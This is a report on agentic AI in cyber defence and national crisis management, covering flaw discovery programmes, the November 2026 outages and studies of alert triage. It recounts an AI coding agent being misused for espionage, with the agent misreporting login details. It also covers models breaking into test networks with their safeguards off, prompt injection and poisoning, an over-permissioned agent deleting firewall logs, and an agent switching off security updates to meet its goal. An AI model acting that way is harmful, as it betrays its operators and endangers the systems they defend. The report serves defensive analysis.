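# Agentic AI in Cyber Defence and National Crisis Management: Benefits and Risks

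## What AI agents are and what cyber defence and crisis management ask of them

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps and take actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Agentic AI means one or more agents together with their tools, memory and data sources. In cyber defence, agents can search software for flaws, sort alarms and cut intruders off from a network. In national crisis management, which covers natural disasters, other civil emergencies and confrontations between states, they can help with forecasts, emergency calls, relief supplies and advice to leaders. In both fields, responses must be fast to limit damage and correct to avoid causing more.

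Governments have begun to commit to agentic AI. In March 2026 the White House promised, in its Cyber Strategy for America, to adopt it quickly for defending networks and disrupting adversaries. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the promise as a sign of how far US policy had moved. It distinguishes AI that assists a human operator from AI that plans and carries out an operation from start to finish.

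### The parts of an agent and one cycle of its work

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share intelligence, and their cyber security agencies also share a description of agentic AI. It appears in ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the initials standing for the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre. The agencies describe agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions, and they list the components around the model:

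- The model is typically a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. It produces the next step, in words or in code.
- Tools are the other programs that the model can operate, such as a search of network records, an email system or a command that disables an account.
- Data sources supply facts from outside the model, for example an inventory of an organisation's machines or a feed of river levels.
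- Memory keeps a record of earlier steps and earlier cases. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, separate short-term memory, which holds the context of the present task, from a long-term store that the agent can search.
- A planning workflow breaks a goal into steps and revises them as results come in.

The people who set up an agent also give it a goal (the agencies' example is "minimise downtime for this server"), triggers that start it working, and permissions that determine which systems it may read or change.

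Suppose an alarm goes off because one employee's account has signed in from two distant countries within an hour. The alarm is the trigger. The agent reads it and searches its memory for earlier trouble with the same account. The model then produces a plan to check the employee's travel calendar and the account's recent activity. The agent runs both searches, the results go back to the model as new observations, and the cycle begins again. If the employee is travelling and an office connection explains the second country, the agent closes the alarm with a note. If the account has started copying files that its owner never opens, the agent may next disable the account or ask a person for approval to do so, depending on its permissions.

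Larger systems divide work among several agents. Lazer and colleagues describe a design in which a coordinating agent passes subtasks to specialised agents that share a short-term memory. Some agents can also create sub-agents without being asked. Dividing the work lets agents run tasks in parallel, but it also means that they use each other's output as evidence before anyone has read it.

### How agents differ from chatbots, scripts and decision support

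A chatbot produces text, which changes nothing in the world until a person acts on it. An agent may use the same model, but its tools and permissions turn the model's output into actions.

Fixed automation also acts, but only in ways that someone specified in advance. Security teams have used it for years in SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC, 2025) explains that these platforms apply "playbooks" that tie certain actions to certain events, such as isolating a machine from the network when a given alarm goes off. A playbook does the same thing every time, so staff can test it beforehand. Even so, a platform that mistakenly acts against ordinary network activity may seriously disrupt an organisation's services. An agent chooses its own steps, so it can deal with combinations of events that no playbook covers,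 but nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

Decision support is AI output that informs a person, who then decides and acts. The output may come from a simple forecasting model or from an agent that has spent an hour gathering evidence.

Lazer and colleagues put these differences on a scale of five levels of autonomy, adapted from academic and industry sources.

| Level | What the system does | Security risk |
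|---|---|---|
| 0, static inference | Returns a fixed output for a given input | Minimal |
| 1, assistive | Follows an explicit instruction in a single step | Low |
| 2, tool-assisted | Works through several steps with tools, by preset logic | Moderate |
| 3, adaptive or semi-agentic | Plans, acts and reviews its own work with little oversight | High |
| 4, fully agentic | Plans, acts and learns continuously on open-ended problems | Very high, and hard to audit |

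The boundaries between levels are imprecise, and Lazer and colleagues place generative AI at Level 0 in one passage and at Level 1 in another. The scale also describes what a system is capable of doing alone, not what its owners allow it to do. A Level 3 agent that may only read records and write a summary is decision support in practice, but the same agent becomes part of the response if its owners let it disable accounts.

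### The work of a security operations centre

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's networks and responds to intrusions. It works from logs, the running records that each device, application and cloud service keeps of its own activity. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers these logs in one place and raises an alert when something in them matches a rule.

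An analyst then triages the alert, judging how urgent it is and whether it is a false positive (a false alarm). If the alert looks genuine, the team investigates how far the intruder has got and contains the intrusion, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. It then removes whatever the intruder left behind, restores systems from clean copies and works out how the intrusion happened. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups this work into detecting, responding and recovering. It places preparation outside this cycle, in an organisation's broader risk management, and expects lessons from each incident to feed back into all of this work.

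Much of the pressure on security teams comes from triage. ASD's ACSC warns that badly tuned rules can swamp a team with false alerts or let real intrusions go unnoticed. Lazer and colleagues put the worldwide shortage of security professionals at almost four million. They see a role for agents at every stage: monitoring and searching for weaknesses before an incident, handling alerts and containment during it, and analysing causes afterwards. They also describe a proposal by Oesch and colleagues to give each agent one stage or one narrow task, since an agent with fewer possible actions is simpler to train and fits the way security teams already work.

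One person usually has authority over an incident. Portland State University's *Incident Response* describes a scheme for students in which an incident commander owns the overall response and decides on containment and escalation. A technical lead directs the hands-on work, while others handle communications and legal advice. The commander's authority comes from the organisation that owns the network and does not extend beyond that network. ASD's ACSC points out that in-house staff generally have the authority to question a user about odd behaviour or to start a response. If a contractor monitors the network, the contract has to set out who is responsible for what.

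### The work of crisis management

Crisis management has similar stages but involves more institutions and much poorer data. To prepare, officials assess a region's hazards, write plans, stock supplies and hold exercises. Warning starts with instruments and forecasters, which may give days of notice before a flood or storm but only seconds before the shaking from an earthquake arrives. Someone then has to decide whether to alert the public and what to say. Response covers emergency calls, the dispatch of ambulances and fire crews, evacuation, medical care, shelter and aid distribution. Recovery can last years and includes rebuilding, compensation and usually an inquiry into what went wrong.

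No single person commands the response to a national crisis. Local services respond first and ask higher levels of government for help when they run short of resources. In the United States, mayors, county officials and governors order evacuations, and a governor normally has to ask the president for the major disaster declaration that releases federal help. In the United Kingdom, the police usually coordinate the emergency services locally, and in the most serious cases ministers meet in the committee known as COBR. When the crisis is a confrontation with another state, heads of government make the decisions, advised by diplomats, intelligence services and military staff. These powers come from law and public office, so an AI agent can draft an evacuation order, but the order is binding only if an official with the power to issue it does so.

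An agent would have less information and fewer past cases to learn from in crisis management than in cyber defence. A security team owns the network it defends, records most of what happens there, and handles enough alerts to learn from its errors. A flood agency relies on a few gauges and phone calls from frightened people to learn what is happening in a valley, and it may face a major flood only once in a generation. Mistakes can also be harder to reverse in a crisis. Many cyber containment measures can be undone within minutes, for example by switching an account back on, whereas sending an ambulance to the wrong address causes a delay that may be fatal.

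Cyber defence and crisis management also overlap. An attack on a hospital group or an electricity supplier is first handled in a security operations centre but can become a national emergency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it highly likely that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure, locking its systems and demanding payment (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

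### The argument from speed

The main argument for giving defenders agents is that attackers already have them. An attacker who uses agents gets through the stages of an intrusion faster, so the defender has less time to notice and respond. If every defensive step waits for a person, the attacker may finish first. Defenders should therefore hand at least some steps to machines.

Evidence for the first step became public in November 2025, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company had noticed suspicious activity two months earlier. A group that it believes, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had misused its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.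 The group got into a small number of them. AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. At its peak the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace no human team could match. But it sometimes reported login details that did not exist or presented public information as secret, and Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

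Labour may matter as much as pace. An article in Just Security cites work by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine, which became cruder within weeks of the invasion as Russia used up its initial technical resources. Agents would loosen that limit, since one attacker could run many copies at once.

The NCSC's assessments grew more urgent during the autumn of 2026. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of an annual review it launched on 3 November, the NCSC judged AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely to change their goals. Martin reported at the time that suppliers were fixing flaws in record numbers and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned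 of attacks run with agents. Its main finding, as reported in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), was a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and made enough noise on a network for defenders to detect them easily.

On 1 December the NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), prompted by a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest of these networks, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while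 an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to finish a much easier test on a small, weakly defended network.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that the model's median cost per success was $168. The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, the network was smaller than most companies' and no security team was watching it. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The NCSC therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could get into some British company networks, and it expects openly available models to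 reach similar ability during 2027. It now wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

The first half of the argument is well supported, but the second half, that defenders should respond with agents of their own, is harder to establish. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why in a post summarised in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He argues that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and that automated tools work well with such signals. Defence often has no comparable signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender's bad repair or badly chosen block can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, because defenders act on live systems, so someone has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

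Chismon does not think agentic defence is ready for organisations to rely on, and he recommends starting with low-risk uses. But his agency is building Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive agents, and says in its annual review that defenders, who own the environment and can monitor and change it, will keep the structural advantage. The two positions are compatible if the advantage takes years to realise. For now, the NCSC's finding that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen suggests that much of the answer to faster attackers is to leave them fewer openings, which does not require autonomous agents.

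The argument applies only partly to civil emergencies. Minutes matter in a flood or a cardiac arrest, but no opponent is trying to outpace the responders, so an agency can take the time to test an agent before relying on it. Confrontations between states are closer to the cyber case, since each side may feel pressed to decide as fast as the other.

### Three kinds of harm

Agents can do harm in either setting through amplified bias, through failure without an attacker, or through deliberate manipulation.

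Amplified bias begins with a skew in an agent's data or design that disadvantages some people or places. The agent's decisions then enlarge it, often through a feedback loop in which those decisions shape the data used for later ones. An agent that learned from past investigations of mostly contractors may flag contractors more often. Analysts then look harder at contractors and find more minor breaches among them, and the new records appear to confirm the suspicion. In a disaster, an agent that ranks districts by the number of damage reports will send relief teams away from districts with poor telephone coverage. The teams file more reports from the districts they are sent to, and the districts with poor coverage fall further down the list.

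Failures without an attacker include false outputs, misread instructions, faults that spread from one component to another, and goals pursued in ways that the people who set them did not foresee. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which switches off security updates because they require a restart. A flood-warning agent could mistake missing data from a gauge that the water has swept away for a sign that the river is low.

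In deliberate manipulation, someone makes an agent serve their purpose instead of its owner's. The main classes are prompt injection, where text in material the agent reads works as an instruction, and data poisoning, where someone corrupts the data a model learns from or looks up. A person may also misuse an agent's access directly. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, an insider with no authority over the firewall gets a software-updating agent to delete the firewall's logs, which it can do because its owners gave it far more access than updating requires. In an emergency, someone could plant false reports in a feed that a dispatch agent reads, drawing ambulances away from the people who need them.

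Any of these causes can produce the same visible result. If ambulances keep arriving late in one district, the agent may have learned from skewed records, it may be using an outdated map, or somebody may be feeding it false calls. Better data would fix the problem of skewed records but would not stop the false calls.

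## Finding and repairing software flaws

Repairing software flaws leaves attackers fewer ways in. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and a patch is a change to the code that removes it. Agents now find vulnerabilities much faster than people can deal with them. Most of the work that follows a discovery still depends on people, and in 2026 it fell far behind.

### From discovery to installation

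Agents have changed the discovery of flaws more than any later step. An agent reads a program's source code, picks out places where it might go wrong, runs the program to check, and repeats this across thousands of files. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tools that help Claude models map a body of code, send sub-agents to scan it, triage the findings and write reports. People still choose which software to scan.

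An agent's report needs to be confirmed by reproducing the flaw, checking that an outsider could reach the faulty code, judging how much damage could follow and making sure that nobody has reported it already. Agents can do much of the reproducing, but how much a flaw matters depends on how people use the software, which its maintainers (the people who look after the code) usually know best. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recalls that Anthropic's model reported five findings when it examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

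An agent can then draft a patch and run the project's existing tests on it. The patch must remove the flaw and leave everything else working. Whoever confirmed the flaw can check fairly easily that it has gone by trying to reproduce it. Checking that nothing else has changed is much harder, because tests cover only the situations their writers thought of, and users may depend on undocumented behaviour. Maintainers therefore read a patch before accepting it. In open-source projects, whose code is public and free to reuse, they are often volunteers.

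The finder of a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and withholds the details from the public, which gives maintainers time to repair it and users time to update. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first. An agent can write the private report, but a maintainer has to read it, and maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports when Anthropic's reports began to arrive.

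A patch protects an organisation only once it is installed. The organisation has to find the machines that need the patch, test it and often restart systems that people are using. No agents yet do all of this unaided. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the NCSC lists fully autonomous repair among the six functions its planned Cyber Shield would need. Automated scanning of British networks, another of the six, already exists in some form.

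### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-controlled evidence on how far agents can get in finding and repairing flaws comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition held from 2023 to 2025. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran it with ARPA-H, a sister agency for health. Researchers at Georgia Tech (part of the winning team), Texas A&M University and elsewhere describe it in *SoK* (2026) as the largest competition so far for building fully autonomous systems that do this work. The teams built their systems beforehand, and the systems then had to work alone.

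For the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find. Seven teams' systems analysed 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so older accounts report lower percentages for the final. The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

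The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, one of which the software's maintainers had found and fixed in parallel. Twelve were in Java programs and six were in C programs. The teams offered 11 patches for these flaws, all for the Java programs, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

DARPA reports a cost of about $152 per task. A task could be demonstrating a flaw, patching one, assessing someone else's bug report or a combination of these, so $152 is not the cost of a repair. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, including $82,000 on language models. That total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, although several teams could patch the same flaw, and the total excludes the cost of two years of development. DARPA says companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting flaws,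 so even $8,300 is modest compared with the larger rewards.

The final showed that a system can find a flaw in unfamiliar code and produce an acceptable patch without help. It did not test the later steps of persuading maintainers to accept the 43 patches and installing them on live services. Afterwards, DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who would use their systems on important open-source software, with a limit of $10,000 per project, and tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found another 83 flaws by March 2026.

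### The defensive programmes of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, so a supplier was deciding which defenders would get the strongest tool. In the first month the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

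Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, adds that their severity was not public, whereas an earlier search of Firefox with an older Claude model had found 22 flaws, 14 of them high-severity. The larger number may therefore include many minor flaws. Mozilla could fix the 271 flaws quickly because it controls the code.

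Progress was slower where the finder and the maintainer were strangers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, some based on the model's rating alone, and the maintainers had patched 75. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

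Part of the shortfall was due to timing, because most of the reports were still well inside the 90-day period. Some maintainers also patch without announcing it. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance reports 97 confirmed patches on the same date, out of 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, looked again when the project was almost five months old. The number of findings had grown to 26,153. Anthropic's public ledger listed 2,736 of them, with 202 marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Its dashboard showed 421 patches, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's count of fixes.

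He also compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. In the May results, the outside firms also disagreed with many of Claude's ratings, upholding 62 per cent of those they checked. The model is much better at recognising a real flaw than at judging how serious it is. If maintainers have more reports than they can read and sort them by these inflated ratings, they will read the wrong ones first.

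| Programme | Reported by AI | Confirmed by people | Patched in the source code | Installed by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final (2025), planted flaws | 54 of 63 | Organisers knew the answers | 43 | Not tested |
| Project Glasswing, open source, high or critical, 22 May 2026 | 6,202 | 1,094 of 1,752 checked | 75 of 530 disclosed | Not counted |
| Project Glasswing, open source, all severities, after almost five months | 26,153 | No comparable total | 202 or 421, depending on the count | Not counted |

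After the May update, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to take its numbers on trust. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but this means outsiders can check only a small part of the total. The last column of the table matters most to a defender. A patch in the source code may take months to reach the machines that need it, so it remains unknown how much safer this work has made anyone's network.

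Companies that repair their own code have been faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They did not have to wait for volunteers or arrange disclosure. Anthropic has since decided to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches deployed.

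In October 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced an agent that helps repair software flaws. Google DeepMind's agent, CodeMender, writes patches. The company reported 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and researchers reviewed each one before submitting it. That number is small compared with the number of flaws Anthropic has found, but it counts flaws that were fixed. OpenAI's agent, Aardvark, looks for flaws and proposes patches for a person to review. OpenAI later introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Tuncdogan treats as a sign that such abilities will spread well beyond one company.

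### The patch wave

Software flaws used to be hard to find, which limited how many patches anyone had to write or install. AI agents have largely removed that limit, and reports now pile up waiting for people to read them. Finding flaws faster only lengthens this queue unless maintainers also work faster. When they do, organisations have many patches to install at once.

The NCSC calls this a "patch wave". Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, blames technical debt, the shortcuts and postponed repairs that build up in old software. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting AI to cause a "forced correction" across open-source and commercial software. He advises preparing before the wave arrives, because skilled people with AI tools are also becoming more likely to exploit flaws at scale, a warning reported in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

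The CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, grew sharply in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports that the year's count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that October's 17,049 entries were nearly four times those of October 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people hunting for flaws with AI. He may well be right, but AI's share cannot be calculated from the catalogue because it does not record how flaws were found. One recount of the records found that the number of flaws needing urgent repair had hardly grown.

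Defenders have less time to fix flaws because attackers are exploiting them sooner. According to VulnCheck, the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The NCSC recommends installing updates by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. The agency also wants suppliers to design software to rule out whole classes of flaw, since patching alone will not deal with the causes.

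The exceptions exist because a patch changes a working system and can break it. The supplier tests the patch on a limited set of machines and settings, while customers run it with old equipment, unusual configurations and programs the supplier has never seen. A careful organisation installs a patch on a few machines first, watches them for a while and keeps a way to undo the change. When dozens of patches arrive in a week, staff have less time to watch each one and may install several together, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused a fault. A faulty patch can also take down systems at many organisations at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

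### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several large American services failed one after another, and many people suspected an attack. Officials pointed instead to a surge of patching, which would make the outages an early side effect of the patch wave. That explanation fits some of the outages much better than others.

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, was the first to fail, on Thursday 12 November. It was down for nearly a day, and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. The company's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in Windows that affected the gateway servers handling Exchange Online's traffic. The defect did no harm until three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft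 Teams had moved onto the same gateways, and North America was at its busiest. Servers then stopped responding, and the service automatically redistributed their traffic. Capacity had fallen by only 14 per cent, yet more than 80 per cent of the affected gateways failed, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

The defect had arrived with an update in July. Slashdot's headline calls the update a fix, whereas Microsoft first called it "an earlier network capacity upgrade". Neither description identifies it as a security patch. *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) reproduces Microsoft's statement, which also describes the cause as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". A few days of extra testing might have helped little, since the defect went unnoticed for about four months.

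On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop since September 2001. Radar and communications had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Deutscher counts over 12,000 cancelled flights, and Lichtenberg counts more than 9,100 on that Friday alone.

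The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that the bad installation of a new router had caused the ground stop, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install the router at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. When they tried again on 13 November, a faulty fibre-optic line caused more trouble, but one of them forced the installation through. The router then flooded the network with messages through a backup copper line. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. In both accounts, the FAA was replacing old equipment, not installing an urgent security patch.

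The other failures were smaller or less well explained. United Airlines lost some of its pilots' software for half an hour, which affected fewer than 150 flights. Customers of the bank Chase had trouble reaching their money, which Chase attributed to a "technical issue". Apple blamed a faulty internal update for an iCloud outage. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network and reported a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. In an interview, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked outages, including the NSA's, to security patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). This is compatible with the NSA's account, since installing patches is part of routine maintenance.

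On the evidence so far, the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) rules out a coordinated attack, state-sponsored activity and any "malign actor" in these incidents. The FBI, whose cyber teams had worked on them from the start, also reported no sign of malicious activity. Clayton attributed the incidents to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. Matishak's *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues gave a broader list of causes at a congressional hearing on 18 November, including emerging AI capabilities and ageing infrastructure as well as patching.

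Blaming AI for a particular outage in this way requires showing that AI found a flaw, that somebody wrote a patch for it, and that the patch broke the service. The FAA's outage does not meet these conditions, because a router installation caused it. Microsoft's probably doesn't either, unless the July update turns out to have been a security patch. Apple and Chase have said too little for anyone to judge. The NSA's outage comes closest. If Clayton is right, a security patch did break the network, but someone would still have to show that AI found the PHP flaw. Microsoft has denied that an AI agent made its faulty change, and at the FAA a technician made the decision.

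It is more plausible that AI has made outages more common in general, even if it explains none of the best-known ones. AI has very probably increased the number of flaws that need patching, and more patching means more changes to live systems, any of which could break something. But nobody has shown that the number of outages has risen. The security journalist Zack Whittaker doubts it in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (2026), noting that Microsoft had a longer outage in September that drew much less attention. He blames decades of underinvestment and the loss of experienced staff, which would leave systems fragile whatever the reason for changing them.

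On 22 November, Clayton predicted more outages as companies and government agencies replace ageing systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chief of US intelligence, Jay Clayton, predicts more tech outages*. That explanation fits the FAA's router better than his earlier remarks about patching. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, plans to ask companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect. Advance notice would let customers prepare for a risky change, but it would have done little about a defect that Microsoft did not know it had installed.

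## Detecting intrusions and containing them

Patching closes some of the ways into a network, but an attacker may get in before the patch arrives or log in with a stolen password. The security team then has to notice the intruder and cut off their access before they do much damage. Agents are already useful for gathering information about alarms and judging which ones are real. There is much less evidence that they can safely act on those judgements without human approval.

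### From alert to recovery

An agent can take part in every step of a response, but its inputs and outputs differ from one step to the next.

| Step | What the agent receives | What the agent produces |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Logs from devices, applications and cloud services | An alarm naming the time, machine, account and suspicious pattern |
| Triage | The alarm and recent alarms like it | An urgency rating and a choice between closing the alarm and looking further |
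| Investigation | Results of searches in logs, ownership records and lists of malicious addresses | A timeline and a report with its evidence |
| Decision | The report, the organisation's rules and the likely cost of acting | A recommended action or a request for approval |
| Containment | An approved action and permission to carry it out | An isolated machine, disabled account or blocked address, and a record of the change |
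| Recovery | The affected machine or a copy of its disk, and clean backups | A list of what the intruder left behind and a plan for removing it |

Ordinary detection software usually raises the alarm, and the agent then investigates, which is most of the work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at a large university investigated alerts by hand. An analyst would check whether an outside address had a bad reputation, find which internal machine had contacted it, work out which device had been using that machine's temporary network address, and look up the device's owner. Each search depended on the result of the last, and analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. An agent can run the whole sequence and write up the findings. It can also widen the search to other accounts and machines when the first results look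 suspicious. Lazer and colleagues contrast this with older monitoring, which relied on fixed thresholds.

A designer can put a barrier between investigation and containment that does not depend on the model. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes a design for a library of defensive agents, each of which investigates and writes a report in a fixed format. A separate file lists the actions the report may request, and ordinary software enforces the list before anything changes on the network. The barrier still holds if the agent has made a mistake or hostile text in a log has misled it.

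Some researchers train models specifically for containment and recovery. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes a model trained on past incident logs paired with response plans. It reads new logs and alerts, proposes several actions and builds them into a sequence. On logs from real incidents, it produced effective plans 23 per cent faster than general-purpose frontier models.

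### Why most alarms are false

Intrusions are so rare that even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that a network records 1,000,000 events a day and that 20 of them are malicious. (These numbers are invented.) A detector that catches 99 per cent of the malicious events raises about 20 true alarms. It wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest, but the rest number 999,980, so it also raises about 1,000 false alarms. About 2 per cent of the alarms are real:

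19.8 ÷ (19.8 + 1,000) ≈ 0.02

Catching every malicious event instead of 99 per cent would hardly change this share. Halving the rate of false alarms would almost double it.

Published figures for alert volumes and false alarm rates in real organisations vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025) cites tens of thousands of alerts a day at some companies and studies in which nearly 99 per cent of alerts were false, but also industry reports that put the share at 40 to 45 per cent. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) gives over 17,000 alerts a week for a typical large company, with just over half of them false. Part of the disagreement is probably due to different definitions of a false alarm. When a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern that turns out to have an innocent explanation, some people count the alert as false and others do not.

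An agent that investigates each alarm can raise the share of true alarms among those it passes on, provided it dismisses false alarms far more often than true ones. If it passes on a fraction s of the 20 true alarms and a fraction f of the 1,000 false ones, the new share is 20s ÷ (20s + 1,000f), which depends on the ratio of s to f.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured both fractions. They replayed the logs of a four-day attack through a working SIEM platform and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Each agent began with a single alert and had to choose its own searches. Five common agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed 40 to 70 per cent of the attack alerts. The simplest and cheapest design missed the fewest.

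The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, when they might only have looked in the wrong place. One design dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, against 30.3 per cent when at least one search found some. Asking an agent to check its own work added more errors than it removed. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

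Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent system that divides the work among three parts. The first gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the reasoning, and challenges the verdict. The third makes the final decision and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took about 13 seconds to process. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first part alone did almost as well as all three together, and the difference could be due to chance, so the full system may be more complex than necessary.

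In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a vendor, tested their own agent on 794 simulated cases, 475 of them attacks. They based the cases on 129 patterns from real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks and dismissed 73.4 per cent of the false alarms. According to AWS, experienced human analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms, but those figures come from everyday operations, not from the same cases.

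Applying these rates to the invented network gives the following results.

| Who looks at the alarms first | True alarms passed on | False alarms passed on | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Best of the five common designs, Tsegai and colleagues | 12 | 1 | About 90% |
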